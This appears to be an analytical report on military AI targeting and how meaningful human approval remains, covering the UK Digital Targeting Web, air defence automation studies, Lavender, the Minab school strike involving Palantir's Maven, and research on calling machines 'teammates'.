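ASGARD is the army's part of the Digital Targeting Web, which the Ministry of Defence wants to extend across all the armed forces. In 2025 the government promised the web more than £1 billion, according to the ministry's *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities*. On 30 June 2026 it announced £1.8 billion for the web in *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), its spending plan for the next four years. Rozouvan (2026), in *UK DIP 2026*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, describes this money as additional and notes that the army used the web with ASGARD in May 2026, in an exercise with hundreds of soldiers.

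The Ministry of Defence wants speed from the web, but has described two different kinds. In the *Defence Investment Plan oral statement*, the Defence Secretary told MPs that the web would cut the time from decision to strike. A commander could take as long as before to decide, and the missile would still arrive sooner. The plan itself also promises faster decisions about how to "degrade or destroy an identified target". Faster decisions leave a person less time to think, unless the software removes enough routine work to make up for it.

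The plan's summary describes a network of "sensors, deciders, and effectors" (effectors are weapons and other means of attack). Drone Wars UK's *UK drones policy* interprets "deciders" as commanders supported by AI. That is probably right, although "decider" is an unusual word for a commander.

In July 2026, General Sir Richard Barrons described the web more fully to the House of Commons Defence Committee in its *One-off Session on the Defence Investment Plan* (2026). Barrons, a retired officer, was one of the external reviewers who wrote the 2025 Strategic Defence Review, from which the web comes. He said the rest of the world calls such a system a "digital kill web", and summed it up as "any sensor connected by data to any effector". He expected the sensors and effectors to include "increasingly autonomous systems". In a passage of his evidence that Drone Wars UK quotes, he described a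 database and a secure cloud, managed by AI and "supervised by clever people". The network would support decision-making, which for Barrons includes ranking targets and allocating them to weapons.

Ranking is already part of ASGARD. Allocating goes further than suggesting, if Barrons chose his verb carefully. "Supervised" is also the usual word for someone on the loop, who need not approve an attack. However, the clever people in his sentence supervise the network, and he did not say what they do when it proposes a particular strike. His phrase about supporting decision-making suggests that somebody still decides. A critic can fairly quote him to show how much of the work software would do, but his words are weaker evidence that nobody would approve attacks.

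Barrons was also describing something unfinished. He and his fellow reviewers told the committee they had no part in writing the investment plan, so his evidence shows what they recommended, not necessarily what the ministry is buying. The ministry's own answers to MPs are more modest. In January, Pollard (2026), a defence minister, said in *Military Intelligence* that the first elements would arrive in 2026 and digitise selected targeting processes. Officials were still working out the details. Later that month Pollard (2026), again in *Military Intelligence*, said plans for a wider web by 2027 were progressing and would include a new office to coordinate targeting across defence.

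In February he told another questioner that the web was not a traditional procurement programme. UK Defence Journal's *UK digital targeting web minimum product due this year* (2026) reported that the ministry regards it as an evolving ecosystem rather than a single platform. Many organisations build software this way for good reasons, but it makes Burt's argument harder to test, because there may never be a final design in which an MP could look up what the software is allowed to do. A new function could arrive as an update, leaving outsiders no obvious moment to object.

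### Aircraft that fly with a crewed jet

The Royal Air Force (RAF) programme closest to the drones Burt had in mind is its autonomous collaborative platforms. These uncrewed aircraft fly with or near a piloted jet and can jam radars, guide weapons or carry out strikes. According to Drone Wars UK, the RAF's strategy divides them into disposable aircraft, aircraft whose loss it could tolerate, and aircraft too expensive to lose. The RAF wanted the second group in its combat force by 2030.

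The 2026 investment plan added £300 million for a larger armed version, which Luke Pollard named StormFighter in July. BAE Systems and Boeing have both offered designs. The Ministry of Defence, as quoted by Drone Wars UK, says such aircraft will extend sensor coverage, carry extra missiles and fly far ahead of the crewed jets. They will steer themselves, and people will command or supervise them. In the plan's summary, the ministry called them "autonomous fighter jets" but did not say there who would release a missile or what that person could see. Officials may not have settled this yet, as rival designs are still on offer.

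The RAF's strategy says that increasing autonomy will let each remote operator command an increasing number of aircraft. This is a second way for machine authority to grow. Suppose an operator directs two aircraft this year and eight in five years' time, with the same rules for approving attacks. No function has moved from the person to the machine, and the team still includes a person, as the ministry's description requires. But that person now has a quarter of the attention to give to each aircraft, and a list of critical functions would not show the change. Burt warned in 2018 that one operator might eventually command an almost unlimited number of autonomous drones.

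The ministry's wording has changed somewhat. In 2018 it used "autonomous" only for machines that nobody could build. By 2026 it was promising autonomous fighter jets and "armed autonomous vehicles" within four years. It still said it had no intention of developing a *fully* autonomous weapon, but that assurance now depends on the word "fully".

### "Take the human out of the loop"

At the end of May 2026, the Financial Times reported that British defence officials were considering whether to lift requirements that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's summary, *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). One official told the newspaper that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop".

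Al Carns, then the UK armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that Britain needed to be able to remove the human from the process when exceptional circumstances required it, according to the Greek news site in.gr's *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026). His reason was that Britain's opponents would not work under the same constraints. He also pointed out that some British missile systems could already find and strike targets with limited human intervention.

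Carns denied that any of this conflicted with official policy and said that Britain would keep applying strict rules to autonomous weapons. The 2022 policy supports him to some extent, because it accepts control through settings chosen in advance. A commander who has fixed the area, the time and the type of target may therefore count as involved even if nobody approves the individual strike. So the published policy does not clearly contain the requirement that officials were reportedly considering lifting.

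That supports the critics more than Carns may have intended. If a minister can propose attacks without human approval and correctly say that the policy already permits them, machines' authority can grow considerably before anyone has to change the description. Rules of engagement or internal directions may be stricter, but then the change that mattered would happen in documents the public does not normally see.

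Officials were considering a change, and a minister wanted to keep an option open, but the reports did not announce a decision. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht, told the Financial Times that such a change could put considerable pressure on the existing legal framework, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Βρετανία* (2026).

Burt had answered the argument about adversaries three years earlier, telling the Lords that it amounts to "if we don't do this, then others will", which people can use to justify any advanced weapon. He added that little information was available about how Russia and China intended to use military AI, and that the ministry did not appear to have seriously considered alternatives such as arms control.

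His first point is fair. The second is weaker after several more years of war in Ukraine. Semafor reported that AI-guided drones there can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off human control. in.gr named Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone that recognises and attacks types of target that people have chosen beforehand. It also mentioned Russian Lancet drones with advanced targeting, although it is unclear how far people take part in the final decision. The pressure Carns described is real, but the clearest example comes from Ukraine, which Britain supports. It also follows the sequence Burt described in 2018, in which jamming breaks the link and the machine takes over what the operator can no longer do.

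Britain has since changed its prime minister and defence secretary, so Carns's remarks may not reflect the present government's view. The new government shows little sign of retreating on AI in general. In October, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that it had "doubled down on its ambitions".

### Automating a task and delegating a decision

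Defenders of these programmes can answer that Burt conflates giving a machine a task with giving it the decision to attack. Many guided missiles change course in flight to reach their targets, but few people would say that the missile, rather than the officer who fired it, decided on the attack. On this view, flying a drone, sorting its video and ranking what it finds are all preparation, and authority stays with whoever finally approves or rejects the attack. Palantir, an American data company that works on British military programmes, takes this position on its own software. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* reports the company's repeated statement that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

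There is some historical support for this reply. Parliament's research office, POST, noted that automatic air defences had been in service for more than 20 years, and cited an estimate that 89 countries used them. The UK's Phalanx gun is one example. But POST found that fixed guns able to aim and fire automatically at approaching humans were not widely adopted, though Israel used them on its borders and South Korea had tried them. If each step towards autonomy made the next irresistible, these guns should have spread quickly too. Their limited use counts against the idea that a slide into autonomy is inevitable, which Burt's "morph into autonomous weapon systems" comes close to suggesting.

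The reply is strongest for tasks like steering and weakest for ranking. Suppose that the Digital Targeting Web ranks 200 possible targets, and that a brigade has the missiles and time for 20. Its officers study the first 20 carefully and refuse two. They have made 20 real decisions, but the software's ranking determined which 20 people they considered attacking and, in practice, what happened to the other 180 targets, most of which nobody looked at. Although humans approved every attack, it would be misleading to say that the machine only did the preparation.

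The effect is hard to judge in this example because a brigade without the software would also have missed most of the 200, and chance or habit would have determined which ones it saw. A good ranking may direct the officers' attention to real launchers and away from lorries. Drone Wars UK's *MoD AI projects list shows UK is developing technology* calls automated target identification an important step towards weapons that operate without human control. It may be, but its effect on which people an army attacks deserves scrutiny even if no further step follows.

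Sir David Omand, a former director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has offered a defence that does not depend on the distinction. In a Guardian interview, retold in Vesti.bg's *Роботи с морал*, he said that as war gets faster, people will inevitably have to be on the loop rather than in it. In 2014 Omand chaired a University of Birmingham commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could tell civilians from combatants or judge proportionality. He now thinks that AI could apply a moral framework that people design and adjust, including in attacks on human targets. Omand in effect accepts Burt's forecast of where the technology is going but disagrees that this is bad. His case depends on how well such a framework would work in combat, and he offered it as a call for more research.

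### What outsiders can check

In 2018 Burt asked the government to publish an annual report on the military autonomy and AI research it had funded. Eight years later Drone Wars UK compiled its own list, published with *Killing By Code*, which briefly describes 26 programmes. The match with the 26 companies in the ASGARD contracts is a coincidence. The programmes range from ASGARD to a virtual assistant for the pilots of the RAF's next fighter, and include projects for the navy, Defence Intelligence and cyber warfare. The group believes that nobody had published such a list before. It assumes that classified programmes are missing, and the ministry refused to give it any details of three RAF projects, Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon.

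A list made at a single date shows how widely the armed forces are using AI, but not whether machines are gaining authority. To show that, researchers would need to ask who identifies the target, who ranks it and how many systems one person oversees, and repeat these questions for each system on at least two dates. Answers from 2018 and 2026 would make Burt's claim fairly easy to confirm or reject.

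Officials' own statements settle part of the question. In British exercises, software now identifies targets, ranks them and suggests how to attack them. Machine authority has grown mainly in the networks around weapons, and less in the weapons themselves, where *Off the Leash* mostly looked for it. A network that does everything except carry out the attack falls outside the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon.

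None of this evidence shows that Britain has removed human approval from an existing weapon or fielded an offensive system that attacks without it. But outsiders cannot easily confirm that approval is still there in each case because, as Watts told the Lords, public sources rarely reveal what the operator does. In Overton (2026), *Britain's military AI revolution*, Iain Overton of the charity Action on Armed Violence complains about this secrecy and about the ministry's reliance on private contractors. He adds in Overton (2026), *Autonomous military targeting*, that the ministry fails to record civilian harm. Such records would let people compare the results of British attacks before and after the software arrived, though they would not show who made each decision.

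## How much does the person in the team decide?

Armed forces rarely publish what their operators do, but more information emerges when a weapon destroys the wrong target. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode and Watts used such accidents to study air defence systems, in which people have supervised largely automatic weapons since about 1980. They concluded that human control had become "effectively meaningless" in some situations.

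Critics argue that during a single attack, an operator may have no chance to think about the target before the weapon fires. They also argue that operators have come to control less over the decades, because engineers have given one task after another to the machine. Burt predicted this shift for drones, and Bode and Watts claim that it has already happened in air defence.

Their study is not independent of the campaign groups. Drone Wars UK published it jointly with Bode's research centre at the University of Southern Denmark, and Burt and Moyes commented on drafts. Justin Bronk, who has written on air defence for RUSI, also commented on them.

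### From gunner to supervisor

During the Second World War, American naval gunners followed attacking aircraft by hand. The Mark 14 gunsight corrected for how far the aircraft would move before the shot arrived, but the gunner chose the target and decided when to fire. Supersonic aircraft and better missiles later left crews less time to respond. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank an Israeli destroyer with low-flying missiles, and navies worried that their crews could no longer react fast enough. The United States developed the Phalanx gun in the 1970s.

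In a modern air defence system, radar detects an object and measures its speed and course. Software compares these with the zones in which the system may fire and with the known flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft. If there are several threats, the software ranks them. The launcher then fires, though in manual mode an operator must first authorise the launch. In automatic mode, the system carries out the whole sequence within limits that people have set, while the operator watches and can abort.

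Automatic mode gives the operator less to do but makes the remaining job harder. For most of a shift, the operator watches a screen that needs no correction. If the software mistakes an airliner for a missile, the operator has to notice within seconds. To do that, the operator must know how the software classifies objects and where it tends to go wrong, have some independent idea of what is in the sky, and be willing to doubt a machine that is usually right. Bode and Watts call this role minimal but "impossibly complex".

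*Meaning-less human control*, Drone Wars UK's summary of the study, attributes the change to the speed of the systems, the complexity of their tasks and the demands on operators.

The most concrete evidence is on speed. Bode and Watts looked up how quickly each system can engage a target after detecting it in automatic mode. The reported time was around six seconds for five short-range systems, including the British Rapier and the Dutch Goalkeeper, and nine or ten seconds for the Russian S-400, which has a much longer range. These figures describe the machine, and nobody timed an operator. If a short-range system fires as soon as it can, a supervisor has at most about six seconds to stop it. A crew in manual mode may take longer.

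Engagements become more complex as the number of targets grows. The S-400 can reportedly engage up to 36 targets at once, and one person could hardly form a separate judgement about each. John Hawley, who studied the American Patriot system, wrote that engagements against ballistic missiles are too complex and too short for a person to take part directly. People involved in designing an Indian ballistic missile defence system described it as so automated that it might need a person only to abort an interception.

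Hawley warned that a person who passively monitors a control station may become no more than a "warm body". Bode and Watts consider strict operator training necessary but insufficient, because it cannot make a person think as fast as the machine operates.

### When approval turns into a veto

Bode and Watts describe the operator's role with a scale of five levels, which they take from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

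| What the program does | What the person does | Position, according to Bode and Watts |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the choice of target to the person | Thinks about a specific target, then starts the attack | In the loop |
| Suggests a list of targets | Chooses from the list | In the loop |
| Selects a target | Approves it before the attack | On the loop |
| Selects a target and attacks unless stopped | Has a limited time to veto the attack | On the loop |
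| Selects a target and attacks | Takes no part | Out of the loop |

Under the usual labels, an operator who has to approve a target is "in the loop". Bode and Watts disagree, because that operator only reacts to a choice the program has made. They add that at machine speed, the approval requirement can become a time-limited veto. An operator who has a few seconds and nearly always says yes will in practice approve unless something looks wrong. The formal rule still matters if the operator freezes, because a system that needs approval is not supposed to attack without it.

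This makes official assurances about approval harder to interpret. In 2014 Lord Astor of Hever told the House of Lords that in British operations a human authorises every release of weapons. He acknowledged that a few defensive systems, such as the Phalanx, can acquire targets without a person, but said a human must still authorise them to fire. If a crew has put a Phalanx into automatic mode, that authorisation can only be the decision to switch the mode on, which determines when and where the gun may fire but not which particular objects it shoots at.

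In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to operate within the bounds of meaningful human control. Its reasons were that these systems work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, attack munitions rather than people, and allow a human to override them. Bode and Watts included both systems in their study partly because of this judgment, which they thought too generous.

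The campaign's conclusion is reasonable for a warship in an empty sea. It is weaker where airliners and missiles are in the same airspace, because the operator's last few seconds to decide may be the only protection against a mistake.

### What five accidents can establish

Bode and Watts examined five failures. Two were friendly-fire incidents involving American Patriot batteries during the 2003 war in Iraq. The other three were shootdowns of airliners: Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, involving the American Aegis system; Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014, involving a Russian-made Buk; and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020, involving a Russian-made Tor. Bode and Watts found that in these cases working with the machine had changed the operators' role, reduced it to very little, and made what was left too difficult.

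These cases were chosen because human supervision failed in them, so they cannot show how often it fails. To estimate that rate, a researcher would also need to count the occasions when an operator stopped a mistaken attack, which seldom make the news, and the many engagements in which the system was right. A comparison with manually operated weapons would also help, since people using those can shoot down the wrong aircraft too.

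A single accident in which a supervisor could not use the abort button properly can still refute any official assurance that having a supervisor with such a button is enough to prevent disasters. The cases also span 32 years and involve four weapons made in two countries, so poor training in one army is unlikely to explain all of them.

The catalogue of 28 systems is meant to provide broader evidence than the accidents. It covers 11 short-range systems, 11 that defend a wider area and six that intercept ballistic missiles, and at least 60 states have operated one or more of them. But it is based on the public sources whose limits Watts described to the Lords, and Bode and Watts call the entries indicative rather than definite. They also could not establish the rules of engagement, so a weapon with an automatic mode may belong to a navy that hardly ever uses it. The catalogue therefore supports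 the claim that automatic operation is widely available, but provides little evidence of how crews in those states behave.

Bode and Watts mostly limit their claims to what this evidence supports, with qualifications such as "in some situations". Drone Wars UK goes further in its summary, saying that the quality of operators' control has become more meaningless than meaningful. Five accidents and a list of capabilities do not establish such a general trend.

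They also argue that states, by operating these weapons for decades with little public discussion, have tacitly accepted a smaller role for people as normal, and that this will undercut any treaty that requires meaningful control. Al Carns gave this argument some support in 2026, when he cited existing British missile systems while defending the option of removing the human from the process.

### Twenty seconds for a target

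The target of an approaching missile has only seconds to respond. A commander planning to bomb a house usually has longer, so if the officer approving the strike has only seconds, somebody has chosen that pace.

The best-known allegation of this kind concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, citing interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender marked people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, as many as 37,000 at one point early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it.

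According to these officers, the main check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their military wings. This could catch a woman selected by mistake, but not a man who had the same name as a militant or a phone that had once belonged to one. The officers said that the military checked a sample of several hundred names, found the software right about 90% of the time, and then allowed its wide use without requiring officers to examine why it had picked a person.

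The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

The two accounts conflict on what the software was for. They conflict less on the 20 seconds than they first appear to, because the officers were describing practice and the military's answer was largely about rules. A military can require an independent examination that its officers, under pressure, do not carry out. The public has only testimony from a few unnamed people and a denial from an institution with an obvious interest. Logs of how long approvals took and how many targets officers refused would be much better evidence.

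If the officers' account is accurate, automation bias only partly explains why they checked so little. The officers said their superiors had decided a thorough check was unnecessary and had accepted a known rate of error. An unusually sceptical officer might have looked harder at a few names, but would still have been working under a policy that treated approval as a formality.

### The school in Minab

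On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The prosecutor in Minab counted 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026). Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) attributed an earlier figure of at least 168 to UN and Iranian officials.

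*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. It draws on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (Hindustan Times) credits the same findings to Bloomberg. Much of the later coverage repeats this one investigation, so the number of articles is not independent confirmation.

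American intelligence had identified the site years earlier as a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Walls and separate entrances later divided the school from the base, apparently by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch, painted walls and play markings on the ground. The school had its own website. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main database used for targeting, which continued to list the site as a military facility.

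The site went into the Maven Smart System with that label, along with other possible targets. Palantir's Maven combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staff plan and coordinate operations. Military Times reported that it also uses Anthropic's AI model Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. The school eventually became one of the targets recommended for the first day. EconoTimes takes this to mean that Maven recommended it, but the Los Angeles Times' wording leaves open whether the software or its users did.

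The officials said that some staff at Central Command, the American headquarters that carried out the attack, relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why. They seem to have assumed that the software had done a check it did not do, a mistake related to automation bias. Bode and Watts's requirement that operators understand how a system works, including its weaknesses, applies here.

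Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This is consistent with its general position that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said that users' understanding of such tools often differs from what the contract provides. Some users thought they already had a check on the data that Palantir did not consider itself responsible for providing.

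After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some. The addition suggests that such a check was feasible before the war. Staff now also have more reason to expect warnings from Maven, and so to relax when none appears.

### "Humans — not AI"

Many people with military experience reject the idea that AI caused the strike. In March, former military officials told Semafor that "humans — not AI — are to blame", pointing to the stale data that people had supplied to Maven. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and had no inside knowledge of the case, told Military Times that it was almost certainly a strike on given coordinates, and that the main problem was how close the school was to a military site. In October, David Petraeus, a retired American general,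 said he believed a person had made the final decision.

A person probably approved the attack on the school in Minab. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans keep final authority over what to attack and when, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that no available reporting shows an AI system choosing the school by itself. Critics who call approval nominal already assume that a person approved. They ask what that person knew and had time to check, which Cooper's statement about final authority does not answer.

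Blaming people is consistent with the finding about over-reliance, since relying too much on software is a human failing. The officials spoke to Semafor months before that finding became public, and the fault they identified, old data, is still part of the explanation.

Military Times also cited Defense Department data suggesting that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time. This figure is alarming but has little bearing on Minab. As far as anyone has reported, Maven worked from a record that already listed the site as military, and did not misidentify a school as a barracks in an image.

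Senior leaders made several of the decisions that left the error in place. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time to finalise each one. Work on target lists that had taken hours in past conflicts took several minutes with Maven. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, leaving Central Command with one specialist instead of ten. None of these specialists reviewed the school, although such reviews had become routine, if not compulsory. Officials said that leaving the specialists out of the planning was a separate decision, not only a result of the cuts.

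It is uncertain whether a review would have saved the school. Specialists normally map a target's civilian surroundings and consider who is likely to be there, so they would at least have had a reason to look at recent images. The UN mission concluded that the United States failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

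### Software, time, data and command

The three cases involve different faults, although critics can cite any of them as evidence that human approval is nominal.

| | Air defence | Lavender, as officers described it | Minab, as officials described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Can select and attack targets in automatic mode | Marked people as suspected militants, with about 10% errors in a sample | Processed a site that its data labelled as military |
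| Time and workload | About six seconds from detection to firing in some systems | About 20 seconds per target, according to one officer | Work on target lists cut from hours to minutes; time for final approval unknown |
| Data | Radar tracks and flight paths that operators may be unable to check in time | Intelligence on individuals, which officers did not have to study closely | A record years out of date, with the correction in another system |
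| Command decisions | When to use automatic mode, and within what limits | To accept the software's choices without a thorough check of each | To attack at great speed and leave out civilian-harm specialists |

In air defence, the speed of the threat explains most of the operator's difficulty. A navy can restrict when its crews use automatic mode, but it cannot give them a minute to consider a missile that will arrive in ten seconds. The officers who described Lavender did not face that constraint, because a commander could have given them an hour per target and attacked fewer people.

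More time alone might not have helped at Minab, because staff who spent an extra hour rereading the same database entry would have reached the same conclusion. They would have needed recent images or another independent source, and a reason to look. If the analyst's note from 2019 had reached the main database, the same hurried process would probably have spared the school, and nobody outside would have learned that staff were trusting Maven to do a check it did not do. A weak approval process can go unnoticed for a long time if the data happen to be right.

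It is also hard to know how much worse Maven made things. People misidentified targets before it became central to American operations, as in Kabul in August 2021, when a drone strike killed ten civilians. A slower staff with the same faulty record might have bombed the school too. But the software plausibly increased the number of targets the staff could process in a day, which gave old errors more chances to get through and left people less time to find them.

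### The unpublished investigation

The Minab reporting still lacks the most relevant facts about human control: who approved the strike, what that person saw, how long they took, and whether they or anyone else refused other targets on the same list. The Pentagon's investigation may contain the answers. Officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for several months.

In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that they planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections of 3 November at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. A defence bill from the House Armed Services Committee would require the Pentagon to give the committee the report within 30 days of completion, so the Pentagon would not have to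 hand it over while officials call the work unfinished. There was still no sign of publication in early December.

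## Does calling a machine a teammate mislead?

Some academics worry that human terms for machines encourage misplaced trust, and others think that official talk of teams misrepresents how people and machines reach decisions together. Some staff at Central Command wrongly trusted Maven to flag old intelligence, but nothing in the reporting on Minab suggests that they thought of the software as a colleague.

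### From "teammate" to misplaced trust

James Johnson, a strategic studies scholar at the University of Aberdeen, argues in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds* (2023) that soldiers who work closely with AI will tend to attribute human qualities to it. He relies on a theory by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues, which holds that people explain a puzzling machine in human terms because they know far more about people than about machines. They do this more when they badly need to predict what the machine will do, and when they lack human company. A soldier on a dangerous mission with software that nobody can fully explain may meet all of these conditions. Designers sometimes encourage this deliberately, because people cooperate more readily with machines that seem human.

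"Teammate" is only one of the cues that could prompt this response, and Johnson does not single it out, but his argument explains how the word might mislead. Among soldiers, a teammate is someone who understands what the others are trying to do, stays loyal under pressure and shares responsibility for the result. In the launcher example, an officer who expects such understanding from the software may assume it would report the families in the house beside the vehicle, but it only compares sensor data with a profile. Johnson thinks people easily mistake a machine's speed and accuracy for tactical competence.

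The name of Boeing's Loyal Wingman drone, one of Johnson's examples, suggests that it will be loyal. A human wingman cares whether the lead pilot survives, but the drone follows the goals and limits people have programmed and has no loyalty to fall back on if those are wrong. Johnson worries more about soldiers' loyalty to the machine. They might come to think that their mechanical "team-members" deserve more protection than the human beings on the other side. A reviewer of his article objected that all-human teams also put their own members before the enemy. Johnson conceded the point but thought the preference more troubling when it favours an object.

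The expectation most relevant to targeting is that teammates share responsibility. According to Johnson, people feel less responsible for a task when they do it with a human-like machine, and they may blame the machine when something goes wrong. Psychologists use the term "social loafing" for the tendency to make less effort when others share the work. An officer who thinks the software has already assessed the target and will share the blame for a mistake has less reason to look at the images again.

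Each step is plausible, but Johnson acknowledges that the evidence for the whole sequence is thin. He found few unclassified military studies, so he relied mostly on civilian research on robots and called much of his discussion speculative. He described the evidence that human-like machines lead to riskier behaviour as "anecdotal" and did not think it justified a ban on designing them.

The step about responsibility is especially uncertain. *Is there a Human in the Machine?* (Johnson, 2024), a shorter version of the argument, suggests that human-like behaviour by a machine might even increase how much responsibility people attribute to its designers and users. It also mentions that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front. Drivers don't think of brakes as colleagues, so people can rely too much on a machine without attributing human qualities to it. Staff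 might have trusted Maven just as much if everyone had called it a database.

Johnson does not want armed forces to stop speaking of teams. He thinks mixed units cannot work without trust and social connection, and that human-like cues can help a pilot anticipate what a drone will do. His remedies include teaching soldiers about the tendency to treat machines as human, training them to resist complacency and regulating the design of interfaces. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, raised a related concern about language. It warned that treating uncrewed systems as if they could reason about morality distracts from writing proper rules of engagement.

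### Experiments on the label

One online experiment supports the first step in this argument, that the description affects trust. In it, 778 people worked in real time with the same commercial language model, described to some as a tool and to others as a teammate. People trusted the "teammate" more and wrote to it in a more positive tone. Whether the extra trust was misplaced depends on whether they also accepted more of the model's mistakes.

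Other results suggest that the label has a limited effect. In a study based on imagined jobs, researchers introduced an AI system as either a tool or a teammate, but participants did not always see it as the researchers intended. Their sense of belonging to a cohesive team depended on how they themselves saw the system. In another study, calling the system a tool made people slightly more willing to adopt it. Armed forces that call new software a teammate to win acceptance for it might therefore make people less willing to adopt it.

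More often, researchers vary whether people believe that their partner is human. If human qualities increase trust, people should defer more to a partner they think is a person. The results are mixed. In *Trust in an AI Versus a Human Teammate*, participants solved chess puzzles and designed trusses, the frameworks that support roofs and bridges. They accepted the decisions of a partner described as AI more often than those of a partner described as human, although the description did not affect how well the pair performed. If people defer to a machine because they think it is a machine, calling it a teammate might do little harm, or could even make them more willing to question it.

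*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that whether one member of a group was labelled an AI or a human did not predict how much people cooperated in a group game. Participants with an AI partner found it trustworthy and considered it part of the team, but saw its role as closer to a tool's. So people can apparently accept a machine as part of a team without thinking of it as a fellow member.

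On the other hand, participants in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* trusted human-like agents more than machine-like ones, as Johnson would expect, and low-ranking agents more than high-ranking ones. The researchers varied the agents' characteristics and rank, not the word "teammate", but the results suggest that trust depends on a machine's rank as well as on its resemblance to a person.

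Replacing one technical name with another may achieve little. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* compared advisers labelled as an AI, a decision-support system or a human. In a follow-up test, trust in the human adviser differed from trust in either machine, but trust did not differ significantly between the two machine labels.

None of these experiments concerned targeting. Two others used tasks closer to military work but did not vary the label. In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours*, players defended cities against missiles with an aiming agent they could override, and the researchers varied how reliable and predictable the agent was. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, participants looked for troop movements in satellite data with a system that was right either 67% or 84% of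 the time. They could accept its classification or review the data behind it.

The satellite task could easily be adapted to test the effect of the word "teammate". Researchers would keep the system's reliability constant, describe it as a teammate to half the participants and as a tool to the rest, and count how many of its errors each group missed. Until someone does this, preferably with serving officers, the claim that "teammate" leads people to approve bad targets remains a reasonable guess.

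### "Team" as a technical term

Defenders of the word can reply that its critics read too much into it. Specialists use "team" for people and machines with distinct roles whose tasks depend on each other. The 2024 RUSI guide's feedback-loop definition is one example, and it doesn't make the machine an equal or give it moral standing. Members of human teams are rarely equals either, especially in an army. A search dog and its handler also work as a team, even though only the handler is accountable for what they do.

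This is a good reply to anyone who claims that the word must imply equality, but a less convincing account of how specialists use it. In *Is it me or is it us*, Müller, Graf and colleagues (2025) had 94 people work with agents of no, partial and high autonomy to see whether more autonomy made them feel more like a team. Two of the measures, whether tasks depended on each other and whether each member had a unique role, fit the technical definition. The others were whether people saw the agent as a team member or a tool, and whether they felt a shared identity with it. Feelings of belonging are therefore part of what these researchers mean by a team.

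Researchers also borrow from studies of human teams. *Teamwork in human-machine teaming*, an editorial introducing a set of papers, describes a review that identified the core of teamwork as inferring others' intentions, communicating with the team in mind and having shared mental models, which are matching expectations about the task and each other. A machine that did all this would deserve some of the trust people give a human colleague. If a machine cannot do this, calling it a teammate describes what its designers hope to build.

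Some defence writers use "team" to mean something like a joint mind rather than just people and machines doing interdependent tasks, so a reader who understands it that way has not simply misunderstood the specialists. In RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (2025), Peter Layton calls human-machine teams "truly new actors" that think about military problems collectively. He argues that because machines handle numbers better than surprise or the will to resist, such teams may drift towards wars of attrition, in which commanders can count the losses. He thinks decision-support software may have had this effect in Ukraine in 2023 but accepts that nobody can prove it.

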